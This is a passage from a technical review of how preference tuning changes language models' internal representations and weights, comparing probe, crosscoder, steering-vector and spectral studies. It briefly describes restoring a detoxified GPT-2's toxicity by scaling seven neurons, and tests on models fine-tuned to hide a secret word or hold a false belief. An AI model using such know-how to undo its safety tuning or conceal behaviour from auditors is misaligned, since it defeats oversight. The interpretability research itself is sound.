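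### Does tuning compress or expand?

Neither description holds for all measures, stages and models. The table lists the results and also includes one from another paper. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning reduced effective dimensionality near the output.

| Measure | Training and models | Change |
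|---|---|---|
| Preference information | All of post-training, Llama and Gemma 3 | Up |
| Preference information | All of post-training, earlier Gemma models | No clear pattern |
| Complexity | All of post-training, Llama and Gemma | Little change |
| Effective rank on web text | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Tülu 3.1 | Up |
| Effective rank on web text | RLVR, Tülu 3.1 | Down |
| Effective rank on prompts and responses | Four supervised stages, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Down |
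| Effective dimensionality near the output | Instruction tuning, several model pairs | Down |
| Recoverable information that helps predict the next token but not the reward | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, artificial sequences | Little change without weight decay |

Some of these results are compatible, because a model can gain preference information while its effective rank falls, if the lost variance was unrelated to preferences. Its effective rank can also rise without any gain in preference information. The two results on effective rank in supervised fine-tuning are harder to reconcile, and resolving the disagreement would require measuring the same checkpoints on both sets of texts.

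Only one row from a full-sized language model isolates preference tuning, and it shows effective rank rising during DPO in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model weights examined in *GRRR* (2026) showed no close counterpart to this rise. In three models with about 7 billion parameters, the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, barely changed between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

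The training stages that use rewards or preferences may also differ too much to group together. DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning and differs from RLVR when measured by effective rank. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead separates supervised fine-tuning from reward optimization. It found that supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the internal geometry associated with repetition and sycophancy, while reward optimization mostly kept that geometry and changed how the model used it. Preference tuning methods also differ from one another. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found that KTO tended to make preferences easier for linear probes to read, while DPO often made them harder to read.

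## What do studies of features and weights find that information quantities miss?

An information quantity summarizes the difference between a model and its tuned version in one number. Studies of features and weights instead look for the parts of the model that changed, and some also test what those parts do. The contrast between KTO and DPO comes from one such study, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, which applied six tuning methods (PPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO, GRPO and ORPO) to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. ORPO adds an odds-ratio penalty to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

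### Reading preferences after six kinds of tuning

The researchers took models that had already been post-trained and tuned them further on UltraFeedback, using LoRA adapters only in the attention layers. For 10,000 pairs of responses, they then subtracted the final-token representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They used a linear probe to distinguish these differences from their negatives (rejected minus chosen), so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the probe's percent accuracy at the best layer.

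| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further tuning | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

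Models did not give better answers when their preferences became easier to read. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, KTO left all three models slightly below their starting scores. DPO left Llama and Qwen slightly above theirs, although it had made their preferences harder to read. The KTO and DPO differences are at most 0.14 points and could be noise. ORPO cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12, which is too large a drop to be noise, so the probe result for Llama after ORPO describes a badly damaged model.

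The design also makes it hard to attribute the differences between methods to their loss functions alone. The methods used different versions of UltraFeedback, and each method's probes used the matching version. Only KTO used its version, so some of its large gain may come from the data. DPO and SimPO shared a version, as did PPO and GRPO, so the data can't explain the differences within those pairs. Training settings also varied. For example, ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's.

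The paper also doesn't specify whether the probe's training set included differences whose mirror images were in the test set. For a linear probe, a difference and its mirror image are nearly the same example, so this overlap would make the accuracies too high.

The drop under DPO may not contradict the rise in preference information that *Learning is Forgetting* found in Llama models, because that paper compared the pretrained model with the final release. Supervised fine-tuning could have made preferences much more readable before DPO reversed a little of the gain. The measures also differ: the probe compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas the soft-entropy estimate pools tokens from all prompts, so differences in length can raise it. Applying both measures to the same response pairs, before and after the DPO stage of one model, would show whether the findings actually conflict.

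### Does rotation explain the result for DPO?

To find out what had changed besides the probe scores, the researchers used sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. Both tools assume that a layer represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, the representation of a polite refusal might be 3 times an "apology" direction plus 1.5 times a "medicine" direction. Researchers name each dictionary entry, or latent, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

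A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each latent j has a single strength f_j(x) for a text x, but a separate direction in each model:

base activations ≈ Σ f_j(x) · d_j(base), tuned activations ≈ Σ f_j(x) · d_j(tuned).

If a latent's direction has length zero in the base model, the concept looks new. If its directions in the base and tuned models are both long but point different ways, tuning seems to have rotated the concept.

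In the six-method study, most latents were shared between each model and its tuned version. The researchers attribute DPO's lower probe scores to rotated shared features and ORPO's to weakened ones. They say KTO kept the shared features useful and added new ones.

Rotating the whole space wouldn't alone change the accuracy of a probe trained afterwards, though, because training could find weights rotated to match. The researchers trained new probes for every tuned model, so accuracy could fall only if the preference signal moved relative to other features.

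Suppose chosen and rejected responses lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, where unrelated features add noise with a standard deviation of 1. Along a perpendicular direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The best linear probe classifies 84% of responses correctly. If tuning rotates only the preference signal toward the noisier direction, the best possible accuracy falls to 77% at 45 degrees and 63% at 90 degrees. If the signal and the noise rotate together, accuracy stays at 84%. Similarly, weakening the signal lowers accuracy only if the signal shrinks more than the noise around it.

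The explanation for DPO therefore needs evidence that preference features rotated differently from the rest. The researchers sorted latents by how far they rotated but didn't connect the rotated ones to the direction that the probe uses. The tools also had problems. Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoders' latents were inactive by the end of training. The paper reports a dictionary of 4,096 features for the sparse autoencoders but tracks features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132, so at least one of these details must be wrong. The researchers did not switch any features on or off, and they describe their evidence as diagnostic, not causal.

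### When a shared concept looks new

Crosscoders can also make a concept look new when the base model already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces this error to the penalty that keeps most latents inactive. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, so its results cover all of chat tuning, not just preference tuning.

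The usual penalty, called L1, multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. This can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimizes (strength − length)² + 0.4 · length for each model. The best lengths are 0.8 and 0, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

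The L1 penalty can also split a shared concept into two latents. The penalty is the same for one latent with a direction in both models as for two latents with one direction each, because the lengths of the directions add up to the same total. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a "base-only" latent and a "chat-only" latent pointed in the same direction.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each apparently chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but many had ratios typical of shared ones. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of texts and doesn't penalize length. It labeled fewer latents as chat-only, but more of them passed the test.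 These included latents for false information, questions about the model itself and several kinds of refusal.

This error resembles the binning problem in the information bottleneck debate, where an effect of the experimenter's choice of bins looked like a property of the network. The six-method study also kept only the strongest latents, but it retained a small L1 penalty, so its counts of new features could still be somewhat too high.

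### How does DPO make a model less toxic?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) provided some of the first detailed evidence about DPO's internal effects in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make a much smaller model, GPT-2 Medium, less toxic. In each feed-forward layer, every neuron has a fixed output vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the representation. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults.

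DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed and the toxic neurons' output vectors were still there. Small changes across many earlier neurons added up to an offset in the input to the toxic neurons, moving the representation out of the region where they activate.

Lee and colleagues also restored the model's toxicity to 0.458 by multiplying the input weights of only seven toxic neurons by ten. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

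This shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by silencing them. Later tests suggest that silencing them explains only part of the reduction in toxicity. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8% of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons, and finds that DPO also activated neurons that work against toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the toxic neurons in several untuned models to their post-DPO activations and let the other neurons respond. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model.

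### Does DPO add the same vector everywhere?

The offset in GPT-2 was fairly consistent across prompts. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that DPO works mainly by adding one nearly fixed vector to a model's activations. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how its final-layer representation changed for each held-out prompt. These changes had cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. Subtracting a multiple of this common vector made the tuned model behave almost like the base model again. They conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves but not what it believes.

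Their theoretical argument starts from the last step of a language model, where the score of each token is the dot product of the final representation h and that token's output vector e. For two candidate next tokens a and b,

log π(a | x) − log π(b | x) = h · (e_a − e_b).

Raising the probability of a relative to b therefore pushes h along e_a − e_b. But this direction depends on the two tokens, which differ between preference pairs. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the formula alone does not imply a common direction across pairs, which requires a further approximation. For longer responses, the formula gives the exact contribution only at the position where the two responses first diverge.

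The high cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because the representations of different texts often have a large part in common. In the earlier example, each representation was a shared vector of length 10 plus a varying part of length 1. If tuning only stretched these representations by 1%, the changes would have a cosine similarity of about 0.995 with their average, even though no preference was involved. Repeating the measurement after training on randomly swapped labels would help rule out this explanation. The subtraction test doesn't help rule it out, because the model computes its output from the final representation, so undoing most of the change there is bound to undo most of the change in behavior.

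A fixed vector could still have very different effects on different prompts. If a model adds the same vector just before it computes token scores, each token's score changes by the same amount on every prompt. Suppose this multiplies the odds of starting with "Sorry" by 7.4. If the base model starts this way 30% of the time on a harmful request and 0.1% of the time on a harmless one, the probabilities rise to 76% and 0.7%. The tuned model responds very differently to the two requests, but only because the base model already distinguished them. The vector can't raise the odds of one token against another on some prompts and lower them on others.

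The six-method comparison suggests that, in at least some models, DPO does more than add the same vector to every response. Adding the same vector to the chosen and the rejected response doesn't change the difference between them, so it could not have lowered the probe's accuracy in Llama and Qwen. *MetaSteer* uses the DPO loss to train adapters in the attention layers, whose effect on the representation varies with the text. The average change lined up with a standard fixed direction for some concepts, but much less for others. Jafari and colleagues gave the model the desired concept along with each instruction, so some variation was to be expected, but their results show that the loss doesn't force a single direction.

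### The spectrum of a weight update

Activations can change almost uniformly even when the change in weights isn't simple. In the stretching example, a weight change that acts equally on every direction still moves all representations almost the same way. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights directly. It uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix from tuning into components ordered by size. With LoRA adapters of rank 64, each change has at most 64 components. The paper calls the largest 16 the head and the remaining 48 the tail.

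Across 12 combinations of models, data and training methods, including DPO and GRPO, a few components of the weight update grew much larger than the rest, but the smaller ones never disappeared. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the update's effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training and ended at 42.0, far above the 1 that a single direction would give. This is the effective rank of a change in weights, not of a set of representations.

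To test what each part does, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train two sets of adapters on tasks with checkable answers, one with data that favored quick, shallow solutions and the other with data that favored step-by-step reasoning. The head produced most of the visible change in behavior when it was loaded into the base model without the tail, while the tail by itself produced very little. When they combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the model behaved more like the one trained in the run that supplied the head.

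The head's size could explain much of this. Suppose the head's 16 components are equally large and make up 69% of the sum of all 64, with the rest spread evenly over the tail. The effective rank is then about 42, as in the experiment, but the head has 94% of the update's squared size. A part that large would dominate behavior even if its directions were not special. Scaling the tail up to the size of the head, or testing 16 random components scaled the same way, would separate the effects of direction and size.

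The tail mattered more during training. When it was removed after every update, the model improved on some tasks but didn't do as well as with full training, especially on unfamiliar problems. Keeping only the part that accounts for most of the final behavior is therefore not enough for the model to learn the full solution. These experiments used adapters and automatically scored tasks, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning on human preferences.

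### Which of these changes could mutual information register?

Exact mutual information (MI) between representations and preference labels would reflect none of them, because it does not change under invertible changes such as a rotation or an added vector. Usable information does reflect the probe results. The mirror-image design makes the two labels equally common, so the formula for a noisy bit converts probe accuracy into information. In Llama, the probe's guesses shared about 0.38 bits with the labels before further tuning, 0.28 bits after DPO and 0.75 bits after KTO. But usable information for a linear probe would not change if DPO added one fixed vector to every representation, even if that vector greatly changed the model's answers.

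Neither quantity identifies the feature that carries the information. Suppose that length and the presence of a source each predict the preferred response 90% of the time. A representation that records only length and one that records only the presence of a source would each share 0.53 bits with the label. If longer answers stop being better, the first representation will predict the label less well, but the shared information measured beforehand doesn't distinguish it from the second. Looking for the latent or direction that a probe relies on can reveal which feature the representation records.

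MI also can't show whether the model uses the information. The tuned GPT-2 still had its toxic output vectors, and researchers learned what these vectors could do only by activating them again. Similarly, in the artificial networks of Li, Zheng and colleagues, probes could still read a variable that had largely stopped affecting decisions. Determining whether a model uses information requires an intervention, which is why the crosscoder results for Gemma are more convincing than those for the six tuning methods. Minder and colleagues tested latents causally by measuring how much of the gap between the two models' predictions the latents could close.

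### What feature methods miss

Measures of the whole model have the advantage of not depending on a list of features. In the toxicity research, a search for the most toxic neurons found a mechanism that was easy to understand but explained less than half of the effect. KL divergence between the two models' outputs would have included the contribution of every neuron, whether or not anyone could interpret it.

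It is still uncertain how widely preference tuning spreads its changes within a model, and this may vary between models. *Alignment may be localized*, a summary of a causal study, reports that in at least one language model, the effect of preference tuning was concentrated in a few circuits in the middle layers. If most models were like this, feature methods would miss less.

Crosscoders are particularly poor at detecting rare changes, as Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder*. A crosscoder learns by reconstructing activations, so it favors the features that contribute most to them. A feature that appears in one token out of 1,000, with a tenth of the usual activation size, accounts for only about 0.001% of the total squared size. The crosscoder can omit this feature with almost no increase in reconstruction error, even if the feature controls an important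 behavior.

An average over outputs can also make a large but rare change look negligible. If tuning changes the responses to one prompt in 1,000, with a divergence of 5 nats on that prompt and none elsewhere, the average KL divergence is only 0.005 nats.

Kassem and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had the base model and the fine-tuned model write responses to general prompts, ran both models on the resulting texts, and added a loss term that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the difference in activations. They tested this on ten models, each fine-tuned for a specific behavior, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. Standard crosscoders missed the responsible features, while the new version found latents that could strengthen or suppress the behaviors. It performed about as well as an existing method that examines activation differences without a dictionary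 of features.
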